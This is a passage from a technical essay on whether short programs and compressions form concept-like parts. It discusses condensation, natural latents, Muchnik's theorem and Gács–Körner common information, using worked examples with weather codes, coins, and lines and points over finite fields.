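Abram Demski points out in *Condensation* that the shortest program for some data could be an "incomprehensible mess", since the mathematics deals only with length. Demski prefers Eisenstat's theory of condensation for this reason, and suspects that many people imagine the shortest program as something like a beautiful scientific theory.

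Demski's example is a weather diary in which each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy. If half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the code 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain is as short as possible, averaging 1.5 bits a day. Each day is encoded separately.

If the three kinds of weather are equally likely and the days are independent, each day carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of information. The best code for single days is still 0, 10 and 11, but it now averages 1.667 bits. Coding several days together does better. Five days can go 243 ways, and eight bits have 256 settings, so five days fit into eight bits at 1.6 bits a day. Larger groups come even closer to the minimum:

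| Days coded together | Bits for the group | Bits per day | Bits for a million days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.66667 | 1,666,667 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.60000 | 1,600,000 |
| 41 | 65 | 1.58537 | 1,585,366 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,584,963 | 1.58496 | 1,584,963 |

One way to pack five days of weather into eight bits is to code sun as 0, cloud as 1 and rain as 2, multiply the five numbers by 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 respectively, add the results, and write the total in binary. *Succinct Trit-array Trie for Scalable Trajectory Similarity Search* (2020) uses the same method to store three-valued digits compactly in a working search program.

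Suppose the weather is cloudy, sunny, rainy, cloudy and cloudy. The total is 1 + 0 + 18 + 27 + 81 = 127, which is 01111111 in binary. If the first day had been rainy instead, the total would be 128, or 10000000. Changing one day flips all eight bits, so no bit belongs to any particular day.

*Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Prefix Sums* (Viola, 2009) outlines an argument that some mixing is unavoidable. Suppose a code wastes almost no space and lets us find the weather on any day by reading only q bits. When the diary is random, those bits behave nearly like q coin flips. The chance of getting "rainy" from q coin flips is a whole number divided by 2^q, so it can't equal the one-third chance of rain in the diary. The closest value is 1/4 with two bits and 85/256 with eight, which is off by only 1/768. A code must therefore either waste some space or spread each day over more bits.

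The shortest program does have to mix the whole diary together here, but doing so saves little. Coding the diary in blocks of 41 days takes only about 400 bits more than coding all million days together, and looking up a day then requires reading just 65 bits.

The mixing also affects the weather record much more than the program that reads it. To recover the third day from a packed byte, a program divides the number by 9, drops the remainder, then divides the result by 3 and keeps the remainder. The same short routine can decode every byte in the diary. In a two-part code, the mixing would tangle only the data and leave the model clear.

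Even the tangle in the data depends on the machine. A machine that used three-valued digits could give each day its own digit, but it would then have to mix coin flips together. Demski also considers an alphabet in which symbols can have any length, so that each kind of weather gets a symbol of exactly 1.585 bits. This removes the need to mix days, but a search for short codes could still return a mixed code, because it would be just as short.

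Coding things one at a time can be much more wasteful than it is for the weather. If a coin lands tails once in a hundred flips, each flip carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, but recording each flip separately takes a full bit. A thousand flips then take a thousand bits instead of about 81. A shorter record can list how many heads come before each tail, using about eight bits per tail, and most people would find this easier to read than a thousand ones and zeros. Describing many things together can make a record clearer or more obscure, depending on how it is done.

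### Fingerprints instead of instructions

A theorem by Andrej Muchnik supports the view more strongly, because it applies to the instructions themselves. Suppose someone has last year's edition of an encyclopedia and wants this year's. Muchnik proved that the sender can compute a kind of fingerprint of the new edition, almost without looking at the old one, that lets the receiver reconstruct the new text and is nearly as short as any message that could do so. The message need not be the list of edits one would expect, giving each place where the text changed and what to put there.

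*Variations on Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem* (Musatov, Romashchenko and Shen, 2009) gives a proof that also shows how the reader decodes the message. Let k be slightly more than the complexity of the new edition given the old one. Together, the programs shorter than k bits can produce fewer than 2^k texts from the old edition, including the new edition.

The sender and the reader share a table that gives every possible text a small set of permitted labels. The reader runs all programs shorter than k bits on the old edition. When a program outputs a text that has not appeared before, the reader gives that text one of its permitted labels that is still free. The message is the label that the new edition receives. The reader stops when that label is assigned and keeps the text that received it.

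The hard part is to show that a suitable table exists. The total number of labels must not be much larger than 2^k, or the message would be too long, and each text must still have a free label when it arrives. Musatov and colleagues first show that a table with randomly chosen labels can satisfy a weaker condition, in which all the texts are known before anyone assigns labels. If the reader uses such a table to assign labels one by one, at most half of the allowed number of texts get no label. The reader then tries a second set of labels for those texts, where again at most half get none, and so on until every text has one.

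Nobody has to transmit the table, because a program can search for the first one that works. The whole message exceeds the minimum length by at most a constant multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the new edition. Given the new edition, a few more bits are enough to identify which of its permitted labels was used. The message therefore can't contain a long list of the places where the two editions differ, because nobody could work out that list from the new edition alone.

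*Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) calls this probably one of the most fundamental discoveries of its decade in the field. *Short lists for shortest descriptions in short time* (2012) explains the underlying idea, which is that a hash value can describe a string if it picks out only that string from a class.

The same fingerprint can work for readers who start with different texts. By a stronger version of the theorem in *Coding in the fork network in the framework of Kolmogorov complexity* (2016), a publisher could send the same message to owners of last year's edition and to owners of a rival encyclopedia. The message would need to be about as long as the one required for the group that is missing more. Its bits would fill different gaps for different readers, which makes it very unlike a part with its own meaning.

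This also affects Kehrenberg's oak leaves. Even if a description separates the blueprint from the individual leaves, it may have pieces that nobody can read. The 500 bits for a leaf don't have to mean "slightly larger, with deeper lobes". They could be a code that only identifies this leaf among all those that the blueprint can easily produce.

However, Muchnik's theorem leaves open whether the shortest program looks like this. A fingerprint needs extra bits for the decoding procedure, and an edit list may need fewer bits. Under Solomonoff's prior, a program a hundred bits longer than another has only 2^(−100) times the other's weight, so being nearly as short may not be enough. Decoding would also take far too long for any real learner, though Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that meaningless programs exist very close to the minimum length,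 but weaker evidence that a learner would choose one.

### Parts that don't last

Concepts should also persist as new observations arrive. *What program structures enable efficient induction?* points out that in Solomonoff's scheme, the shortest program after one more observation might look nothing like the current one. The essay contrasts this with people and animals, who seem to learn by modifying what they already believe, and it treats modularity as a separate goal.

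The three unrelated blocks P, Q and R from the previous section show how this can happen on a small scale. A program containing PQ, PQR and QR could save 14 bits with a subroutine for either PQ or QR. If one more QR appears in the data, a subroutine for QR saves 46 bits, while one for PQ still saves 14. A learner that had been using PQ would have to abandon it, even though nothing it had observed was wrong. Such a change is less likely for a part with thousands of uses, because a single observation makes little difference to the savings.

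### Whether a tangled program is modular inside

A commenter on Kehrenberg's essay predicted that even one big shortest program for the whole world would be roughly modular if we looked closely enough. The commenter argued that it would in effect call functions over and over, even if nothing in it was labelled as a function, because otherwise it wouldn't be the most efficient compression.

The collapse into a single prototype doesn't refute this view. The shortest program for the hundred leaves might well store the blueprint once and use it a hundred times. But Kehrenberg's cost function depends only on a program's total length, so a tidy program and a tangled one of the same length score the same.

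But the commenter's argument doesn't establish that the program is tidy, either. An efficient program can't contain long repetitions, but it can avoid them without functions, by using copy instructions, adjusted probabilities or fingerprints. The commenter also cited the partial success of sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking down a neural network's internal activity into recognisable features, and signs that different networks represent the world in similar ways. This is good evidence that some systems trained to predict acquire concept-like parts. It's weaker evidence about shortest programs, because a trained network isn't the shortest program for its data, and its parts could come from its architecture or its training.

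To test the prediction, we would need a method for finding parts in a program whose parts aren't labeled. Rosas (2025) offers a framework of roughly this kind for transducers, which are models that take in a stream of inputs and produce a stream of outputs. It splits a large transducer into smaller, easier-to-interpret ones that each handle some of the inputs and outputs. But finding a modular program that behaves the same way as a tangled one doesn't show that the original was modular. The commenter needs the parts to exist in the original program itself, so that changing one has a limited and predictable effect on the rest.

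The method would also have to find no modules in some programs, since anyone can cut a program into pieces and call them modules. We could then use it to compare programs of different lengths that produce the same data. If efficiency makes programs modular, the parts should remain separate, or become more so, as the programs approach the minimum length. If the last few savings always come from making the parts depend on each other, the commenter is wrong about the shortest program, though perhaps right about slightly longer ones. Finding very short programs that are hard to read wouldn't show that the commenter is wrong, because a program can have separate parts that nobody has yet identified.

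## The view that concepts need a demand beyond brevity

If a tidy program and a tangled one can be equally short, a learner that considers only length has no reason to prefer the tidy one. People who hold the third view therefore add a requirement besides length. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also counts the work of looking things up. John Wentworth and David Lorell add conditions under which one learner can translate its concepts into another's. Others point to the work of revising a program when it makes a mistake.

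### Notebooks at an information desk

In *Condensation*, Demski explains Eisenstat's theory by imagining an information desk. The clerks have a fixed list of questions that visitors may ask, and they keep the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with one or more of the questions. A visitor asks one or several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched, regardless of how much text is stored or how much work the clerk does to decode it.

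Suppose there are two questions. Their answers share 10 bits of information, and each answer also has 5 bits of its own. The clerks could organise this in three ways, with these costs in bits:

| Scheme | First question | Second question | Both | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A separate notebook for each answer | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| A shared notebook and two private ones | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

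The single notebook and the three smaller ones both take 20 bits, so a search for the shortest description can't distinguish them. They differ in how much a clerk has to fetch. With the single notebook, a clerk answering one question has to fetch 5 bits that matter only to the other question.

Condensation also avoids the collapse of Kehrenberg's scheme into one prototype for the entire world, because such a prototype would be a notebook with every tag, and the clerk would have to fetch all of it to answer any question. The interpreter that spoiled Kehrenberg's third attempt is also less of a problem. Demski expects one notebook to have every tag and contain instructions for reading the others, much like an interpreter. But if the interpreter's input is a single long program for the whole world, the clerk has to fetch that program for every question.

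Without the tagging rule, clerks could fetch whichever notebooks they liked, so they could keep one for the first answer, one for the second, and another for visitors who ask both questions. They would retrieve 15, 15 and 20 bits, as in the best scheme, but no notebook would hold just the shared information. However, the notebooks would take up 50 bits in total, and with twenty questions there would be over a million of them, one for each combination of questions.

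Demski finds the tagging rule artificial and suggests a trade-off between storage and retrieval instead. In this example, nearly any trade-off gives the right result, because the scheme with a shared notebook ties for the least storage and for the least retrieval effort. It therefore wins as long as both get some weight. In messier data, dividing a description into parts uses some extra bits, so the result would depend on the weight given to retrieval.

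### Given variables, latent variables and scores

Eisenstat's 2025 paper states the theory in terms of random variables. The questions are the given variables, X₁ to Xₙ, and the notebooks are latent variables. The contribution relation replaces the tags and specifies which givens each latent helps to reconstruct. Let Y_S be the latent that contributes to exactly the givens in the set S. Each given must be computable from the latents that contribute to it.

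The theory measures size by entropy. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits an ideal code needs to record X, and H(X|Y) is the average number still needed by someone who knows Y. For a set A of givens, the simple score is the sum of the entropies of all latents that contribute to anything in A.

The simple score is often too high, because it treats every notebook as if the clerk had to decode it alone. A clerk who fetches a notebook on fluid mechanics also fetches the one on differential equations, so the first can assume the contents of the second. The conditioned score allows for this:

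conditioned score of A = sum of H(Y_S | all latents above Y_S), over every S that overlaps A

A latent is above Y_S if it contributes to everything in S and to something else as well.

Jan Kirchner works through a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then picked at random from that topic's pair, "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The three words contain four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice within the pair.

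Suppose we file the topic under all three words, and also file each full word under itself. The topic takes 1 bit and each full word takes 2, so the simple score for all three words is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. Someone who knows the topic needs only one more bit for each word, so the conditioned score is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Neither score can be lower than the answers' entropy, because the latents have to contain the answers. A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals this minimum for every set of givens. If its simple score does too, Eisenstat calls the condensation simply perfect. Filing full words under the topic is perfect but not simply perfect. Replacing each full word with "first word of the pair" or "second word of the pair" makes it simply perfect.

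A file's tag matters as much as its contents. In one of Kirchner's examples, the topic contributes only to the second and third words, so the file for the first word must also contain the topic. Answering a question about the first two words then takes 4 bits instead of 3, because the clerk reads the topic twice.

### When perfect condensation is possible

The excess of the conditioned score over its minimum is the sum of two quantities. Let Y_A stand for all the latents that a clerk fetches for the questions in A, and X_A for the answers. Then

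excess = H(Y_A | X_A) + [conditioned score of A − H(Y_A)]

H(Y_A | X_A) is the irrelevant information, which the answers don't determine. The quantity in brackets is the information that the clerk reads more than once. Neither can be negative. At the information desk, the single notebook has 5 irrelevant bits when a visitor asks either question alone, and the two separate notebooks repeat 10 bits when a visitor asks both.

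A perfect condensation must have no excess of either kind for any set of questions. This is possible exactly when two conditions hold. First, each given must by itself determine every latent that contributes to it, so one example is enough to recover everything above it. Second, any dependence between latents must come from the latents above them, so "cat" and "dog" in Kirchner's example are related only through their topic.

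Some data can't meet these conditions. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, so no information can be recovered from one variable and also from another. The only useful latents are therefore private ones, which take 3 bits for all three variables when 2 would be enough. Demski notes that in some cases even an approximately perfect condensation doesn't exist, because variables can be informative jointly without being informative in pairs.

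When a perfect condensation exists, it's also as short as possible, because the latents for all the givens together take no more bits than the entropy of all the data. Requiring each retrieval to read few bits then only rules out tangled descriptions of the same length. When no perfect condensation exists, a learner may have to accept a longer description to answer questions by reading fewer bits.

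Condensation also doesn't determine how information is organized within a notebook. We could scramble the 10 shared bits at the information desk with any reversible code, and no score would change. If those bits described two unrelated facts that both questions depend on, condensation wouldn't separate them. Adding a question that depends on only one of the facts would give the clerks a reason to put the facts in separate notebooks.

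### Agreement between learners

A concept-like part should also turn up in other learners. Eisenstat proves that, for any two perfect condensations of the same givens and any set S, the latents at or above S in each condensation determine the latents at or above S in the other.

The argument is easiest to follow with two questions. Suppose Alice and Bob have each organised a perfect set of notebooks, and one of Alice's notebooks is tagged with both questions. The answer to the first question determines what is in that notebook, so Bob's notebooks for the first question also determine it. The same is true of his notebooks for the second question. Once we know the notebooks that Bob has tagged with both questions, the rest of his notebooks for one question carry no information about the rest for the other. Anything that can be recovered from his notebooks for either question alone, including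 the contents of Alice's notebook, must therefore already be in the notebooks he has tagged with both.

The theorem has to include the latents above S because learners can divide information differently between levels. In Kirchner's example, one learner might record "cat" and another "first word of the pair". If we know only that a word is the first of its pair, we can't tell whether it is "cat" or "hammer". If we also know the topic, we can work out either learner's record from the other's.

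A weaker theorem covers imperfect condensations, in which some of one latent's information may leak into its neighbours. It limits how many bits can be missing when we reconstruct a latent from a somewhat larger group of latents in the other condensation. The limit rises as the two conditions fail more badly. It also rises with the number of groups the proof combines, because each step adds some error.

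In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat defines a relaxed version called almost perfect condensation. The number of latents must be limited, and the latents must be nearly independent apart from what they share through those above them. A single given no longer has to determine a latent. Instead, any set that includes more than some fixed number of the givens it contributes to must nearly determine it. Eisenstat outlines three results:

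- If the sets of givens that different latents contribute to differ enough in both condensations, the latents match one to one.
- If they differ enough in only one, each of its latents matches a group of latents in the other.
- If they differ enough in neither, a small set of latents in either condensation still determines each latent in the other.

In Eisenstat's example, a collection of dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls from two of them. No single observation reveals a die's bias, so the strict conditions fail. If each die contributes to enough observations and the pairings are spread evenly, the biases form an almost perfect condensation. Eisenstat admits that the example is somewhat artificial.

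Concepts are harder to separate in more realistic data. For example, one latent might represent the overall shape of a tree, and another might represent one of its branches. To recover the tree's shape, we need observations from all over it, perhaps including the branch. But to treat the tree and the branch as separate concepts, we need to be able to recover the tree's shape without observing that branch. This works if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, and becomes harder as the two get closer in size.

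The units used to describe a random walk, where something moves up or down at random at each step, are arbitrary. One learner could record the position at the halfway point as its first landmark and then keep subdividing each half, while another could start two-fifths of the way along. Both learners would agree about the walk, but no landmark in one scheme would correspond to a single landmark in the other, though a few landmarks from one scheme would determine each landmark in the other. If many natural concepts are like this, learners could translate between their concepts without having the same ones.

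### Coin flips in the algorithmic version

*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a version of condensation that uses programs and strings instead of random variables. In this version, a top program can look things up in a list of strings. To score some observations, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still prints those observations correctly, then add up the lengths of what is left.

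A good condensation of an image of two red squares on a black background would have one string for the background, one for what the squares have in common, and one for each square. Getting a single red pixel right requires the top program, the common string and the string for that pixel's square, which is a lot for one pixel. The same three pieces are enough for every pixel in that square, so they are efficient for a question about the whole square.

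Demski points out that a search for the shortest description can fail to find a coin's bias. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and each flip is recorded in a separate string. Each string takes at least one bit, whether or not the program includes the bias. Including the bias only makes the description longer, so the learner has no reason to posit it.

Grouping the flips would make the bias useful, but then answering a question about one flip would require fetching its whole group. This would bring back the mixing that made the weather diary hard to read.

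The proposed repair, which *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* attributes to Eisenstat, lets the top latent assign probabilities to the strings below it. The size of each string is then the negative logarithm of its probability instead of its length. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, each head counts as about 0.51 bits and each tail as about 1.74, so a thousand flips with 700 heads take 881 bits instead of 1,000. If stating the bias takes 10 bits, the net saving is 109 bits. Demski's alphabet, whose symbols can have any length, would have much the same effect.

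The repaired version still has a break-even point. Knowing the bias saves about 0.12 bits per flip on average, so a 10-bit latent is worthwhile only for questions about roughly 85 flips or more. For a question about one flip, the clerk fetches about 11 bits instead of one. The probabilistic version doesn't need the repair, because random variables can have fractional amounts of entropy, but a single flip still reveals very little about the bias. Treating long runs of flips as the givens works much better.

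### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell propose a similar theory of natural latents. A latent Λ is natural over some observed variables if the variables are independent of one another once Λ is known (mediation) and each variable alone is enough to work out Λ (redundancy).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant one. The shared 10 bits at the information desk are also natural over the two answers.

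The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. If two variables share information only through one latent, that latent must determine anything that each variable reveals on its own. Two natural latents over the same variables, which satisfy both conditions, therefore determine each other.

Wentworth and Lorell use this to say when Alice can be sure that Bob's concepts include hers. They assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observed variables, and that each uses latents that explain all the dependence between those variables. If Alice's latent is natural, it's a function of Bob's, whatever Bob has chosen. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either variable as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

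The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin of completely unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. Seeing one batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

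Results from 2026 connect natural latents with condensation. Any natural latent gives a condensation with one latent at the top and a private latent for each variable. Conversely, we can take a condensation, choose some of the givens, and collect every latent that contributes to at least two of them. This collection makes the chosen givens independent, but recovering it may require all of them except one. It meets the stricter redundancy condition if the chosen givens have no further structure that only some of them share.

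The hundred oak leaves from the previous section show the difference. All of them share a 10,000-bit blueprint, and the ten leaves on each tree share another 200 bits. The natural latent for ten leaves from ten different trees is the blueprint, while for ten leaves from the same tree it also includes that tree's 200 bits.

All hundred leaves together have no natural latent. The blueprint alone doesn't explain why leaves from the same tree are alike, and a latent that also covered all ten trees would take 12,000 bits, which nobody could recover from a single leaf. Any 99 leaves would be enough to recover it, because they include leaves from every tree. Condensation handles the whole collection by giving the species, each tree and each leaf its own latent.

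### Two Solomonoff inductors in a bar

Wentworth and Lorell's essay *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* applies natural latents to shortest programs. In their example, a customer and a bartender are both idealised learners of Solomonoff's kind. The customer points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings the drink the customer expected. Wentworth and Lorell want to explain how the two agree on what counts as the same kind of drink after so little communication.

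Let x₁ to xₙ be descriptions of individual drinks. Mediation now means that Λ, together with a separate string of details for each drink, is within ε bits of the shortest description of this form that covers all the drinks. Redundancy means that, for each drink taken alone, Λ plus one string of details is within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink. If the customer has a latent Λ and the bartender has Λ′, and both satisfy both conditions, then

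K(Λ|Λ′) and K(Λ′|Λ) are at most O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x is all the drinks together. A short program can therefore turn either latent into the other.

Each condition alone has a trivial solution. A latent that contains every drink satisfies mediation, because the details only need to specify which drink to print, but it's far longer than a description of any one drink needs to be. An empty latent satisfies redundancy, but then the description of each drink repeats whatever the drinks share. Only the two conditions together force the shared information into its own part. They don't require giving up much brevity, because mediation allows only descriptions that are nearly as short as possible.

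To handle several kinds of drink, the learners sort the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and shares no information with the other groups. There is at most one such sorting, because two drinks must be in the same group exactly when they share information.

Real drinks wouldn't sort so neatly, because beer and vodka are both liquids that come in glasses. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the learners can measure complexity relative to shared background knowledge, which would already cover liquids and glasses. Their best guess is that natural latents organise most of this knowledge too. That is plausible, but the learners' agreement about drinks would then depend on earlier agreement about many other things.

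The essay doesn't prove that natural latents exist for any particular set of strings. A reviewer suggested an example in which one complicated program produces many outputs from long random inputs. The program would probably be a natural latent over those outputs, since it's all they have in common.

### Programs that need revision

*What program structures enable efficient induction?* argues for modules on the grounds that a learner keeps discovering mistakes. In a modular program, only a small part could be responsible for a given wrong prediction. The learner can fix that part and leave the rest alone.

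Dividing a program into modules could make errors much easier to correct. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits and flipping ten of them would correct an error. If those ten could be anywhere, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations to try. If the program consists of fifty 20-bit modules and the ten bits are all in the same one, there are 184,756 combinations to try if the learner knows which module to change, or about nine million if it has to try every module.

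A program's length doesn't measure how easy the program is to revise. Ease of revision matters only to learners with limited time, and Solomonoff's idealised learner wouldn't benefit from it because it never has to repair a program. The benefit also depends on which changes are needed. If a typical discovery required changing one bit in each of ten modules, dividing the program into modules would help much less. The argument therefore predicts modules mainly where changes tend to be local, which experiments with changing tasks can test.

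Fixed modules may not be enough either. In a discussion of the essay, its author says that a flowing fluid can be described as regions of space, which always have the same neighbours, or as particles, whose neighbours change as they move. A program that can represent both needs connections that depend on the current state, so revising one part may affect different parts at different times.

### Where the questions come from

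The main objection to condensation is that the concepts may already be in the questions. *Condensation* acknowledges that dividing observations into variables imposes a conceptual frame. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem likewise assumes that both learners divide the observations in the same way. In the bar example, the learners have already picked out individual drinks, an assumption Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification".

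The best notebooks depend on the questions they are used to answer. If the questions are how each of two coins landed, the best notebooks record one coin each. If the second question is instead whether the coins match, the second notebook records that. Both sets of notebooks contain the same two bits, and each is perfect for its own questions. If the only question is "What is all the data?", a single tangled notebook is perfect, and condensation is no different from compression.

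Kirchner's experiments suggest that this matters in practice. Kirchner extracted features from small language models, treated them as latents, and scored them with word positions as the givens. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the best method got 86 percent of the way to the ideal score. It also found useful latents in the opening words of children's stories, including one for "once upon a time there was a". But on random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately.

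The patterns in web text don't line up with fixed positions in a random stretch of text, so Kirchner doesn't conclude that web text lacks concepts. Givens such as phrases might work better, but a phrase is already a grammatical concept. Kirchner also didn't test the theory's central claim, that two condensations with good scores contain the same latents.

One reply is that the questions can be much simpler than the concepts they lead to. A learner that is asked only about individual dice rolls may posit a bias, though none of the questions is about bias. Demski emphasises that latents don't have to be definable in terms of the givens, so condensation can add new concepts to a learner's vocabulary. On this reading, the theory explains how learners who agree about a few concrete things come to share more abstract concepts.

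Learners also don't need to agree about every question. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem needs only two shared variables, and any two drinks are enough to determine a natural latent over many drinks. A few differences in how the learners sort the drinks should therefore matter little.

This is a good reply when the learners already recognise dice rolls or drinks as separate things. To show that concepts can emerge from almost nothing, one would want to start from something like the colours of individual points in an image. Eisenstat sees reasons to doubt that ordinary visual scenes have almost perfect condensations of this kind, so the theory is weakest when the questions assume the least about what learners already recognise.

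It may also be a mistake to want concepts that don't depend on any questions. The reviewer of the bar essay argued that real categories partly reflect what a learner values, because some features matter more to its decisions. Condensation can represent this through the choice of questions. A customer who must avoid alcohol has a reason to ask about it, and may form different categories from someone who cares only about flavour. According to Demski, Eisenstat regards Wentworth's approach as too objective and wants a theory in which learners can share concepts without one correct way to represent the world.

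## Whether shared information can always be separated into a part

The view that short programs factor out whatever repeats assumes that a program can store what two things share in a part that both use. Sometimes this is easy, as *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* shows with two overlapping pieces of a random string. Let x be the first 200 bits of a string of 300 coin flips, and let y be the last 200. Each takes about 200 bits to describe and together they take 300, so their mutual information is 100 bits. Those bits are the middle third of the string, which a short program can cut out of either x or y.

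Two objects can have a lot of mutual information even though no such string contains it. Péter Gács and János Körner showed this for random variables in 1973, and Andrej Muchnik later proved the same for individual strings.

### A point and a line

The clearest example uses geometry over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work. The whole numbers modulo 7 are one such field. A line consists of all points (u, v) with v = au + b, so the slope a and the intercept b specify it. For example, the line with a = 3 and b = 2 passes through (4, 0), because 3 × 4 + 2 = 14, which equals 0 modulo 7.

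If a, b and c are chosen at random from a field with about 2^100 elements, each takes 100 bits. The line (a, b) then takes 200 bits. The point on it with first coordinate c is (c, d), where d = ac + b, and it also takes 200 bits. Together the line and the point take only 300 bits, because a, b and c determine both. They therefore have 100 bits of mutual information, like the overlapping strings.

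However, no 100-bit string is easy to compute from both. Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues (2002), in *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, proved that every string z satisfies

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|point) + 2K(z|line) + O(log n)

where n is the number of bits per field element. If a 5-bit program could compute z from the point and another 5-bit program could compute it from the line, z would have at most about 20 bits. For z to have 100 bits, the two programs would need at least 50 bits between them. These figures leave out the logarithmic term, which is small only when n is large.

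The proof depends on the fact that two lines meet in at most one point. Suppose short programs could compute the same 100-bit string from a line and from any point on it. We could then sort all lines and points into 2^100 groups by this string. If the groups were equal in size, each would contain about 2^100 lines and 2^100 points. There are 2^300 ways to choose a line and a point on it, so each group would contain 2^200 of these pairs. Every line in the group would then pass through every point in it, which is impossible.

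Since two lines meet at most once, a group of this size can contain at most about 2^151 pairs. All the groups together cover at most 2^251 of the 2^300 pairs, or about one in 2^49, so a randomly chosen pair is almost certainly in none of the groups. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* (Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin, 2017) gives a textbook version of this proof.

### Short programs with no common part

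One short program for the pair stores the line and c, then computes d = ac + b. Another stores the point and a, then computes b = d − ac. Each stores 300 bits, plus a few for the arithmetic. Neither program has a 100-bit part that the line and the point both use. The first program has to read all 300 bits to print only the point, although the point has only 200. The second has the same problem when it prints only the line.

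The rule d = ac + b is still reusable. A program describing thousands of lines, each with a point on it, would store this rule once, and "lies on" is a good concept. The theorem concerns the 100 bits of information specific to each pair.

Those bits are useful even though they don't form a part. Suppose Alice knows the line and Bob knows the point. If Alice publicly announces the slope, Bob can work out the intercept, which serves as a 100-bit secret key. An eavesdropper who hears only the slope knows nothing about the intercept. Romashchenko (2025) explains in *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings* that mutual information is the length of the longest secret key that two people can agree on through public messages. For a random line and point, Alice and Bob must exchange about 100 bits even if they want a much shorter key.

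### The most one can extract and the least that separates

Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, considers describing two strings with three messages, one shared and one private to each string. The shared message and a string's private message are together enough to reconstruct that string. There are two ways to require that such a split wastes nothing.

Suppose we describe two strings using a shared message. We can require that recovering either string alone takes no more bits than its shortest description. The Gács–Körner common information is the length of the longest shared message that meets this requirement. It is the most shared information that one can extract from each string separately.

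Alternatively, we can require that all three messages together are no longer than the shortest description of the pair. The Wyner common information, named after Aaron Wyner, is the length of the shortest shared message that allows this. It is also the length of the shortest message that makes the two strings independent once the message is known.

For random variables, the same definitions apply to long series of independent samples. The Gács–Körner common information is never more than the mutual information, and Wyner's is never less. The approximate values in bits for three pairs are:

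| Pair | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping strings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random line and a point on it | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 tosses of two fair coins that agree 90% of the time | 0 | 531 | 873 |

To separate the line from the point without waste, the shared message must contain the whole line or the whole point, which takes 200 bits. For the coins, we can imagine a hidden coin that each visible coin copies with a 5.3 percent chance of error. The visible coins are independent given the hidden one, but neither determines it. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes variables like these, which are "highly correlated and yet have nothing explicitly in common".

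Both measures equal the mutual information when the two variables have an exact natural latent. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) proves this for the Gács–Körner measure. When the variables have no exact natural latent, any shared part either leaves out some of the mutual information or contains something that one of the variables doesn't determine.

### What a forced shared part costs

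A learner could insist on a shared part anyway and accept a longer description. Let x be the line, y the point, and z a 100-bit shared part. If neither private message is more than twice as long as the other, the bounds that Chernov and colleagues prove give

K(z) + K(x|z) + ½K(y|z) ≥ 300

K(z) + K(y|z) + ½K(x|z) ≥ 300

Adding these shows that the private messages take at least 267 bits together, so the whole description takes at least 367 bits, compared with 300 for the shortest. If the private messages are less equal in length, the total is at least 400. Describing the line and the point separately also takes 400 bits, so a 100-bit shared part saves at most a third of the information they have in common.

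In some fields, a larger shared part can reduce the total number of bits. A field with exactly 2^100 elements contains a smaller field with 2^50 elements. Chernov and colleagues use the smaller field to sort the pairs into 2^150 groups, each involving only 2^100 lines and 2^100 points. Naming the group takes 150 bits, and naming the line and the point within it takes 100 bits each, for a total of 350.

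Romashchenko proved that this is impossible when the field has a prime number of elements, because such a field contains no smaller field. In both kinds of field, the line and the point each take about 200 bits and the pair takes about 300, so these lengths don't determine how much of the shared information a part can hold. Romashchenko wrote in 2025 that the best trade-off was still not fully understood.

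### When the higher-level variable adds a bit

A much smaller example also has no perfect condensation. It consists of two fair coin tosses and a record of whether the results differ, which is their exclusive-or (XOR). Ruthenis's hierarchy has trouble with this example.

In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Ruthenis uses the term "synergistic" for information that only the two coins together reveal, and argues that high-level features often depend on such information. Suppose every picture in a collection is a grid of 100 by 100 cells with eight adjacent cells lit. The shape of the lit area is an obvious feature, but knowing it reveals almost nothing about any particular cell.

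Ruthenis therefore adds a new variable for the synergistic information in each group of variables. Ruthenis concedes that for the two coins, this produces a three-bit description of two bits of data. Unlike shared information, the XOR can't be deleted from the old variables, because neither coin on its own contains any information about it. A program could drop any one of the three bits equally well and compute it from the other two.

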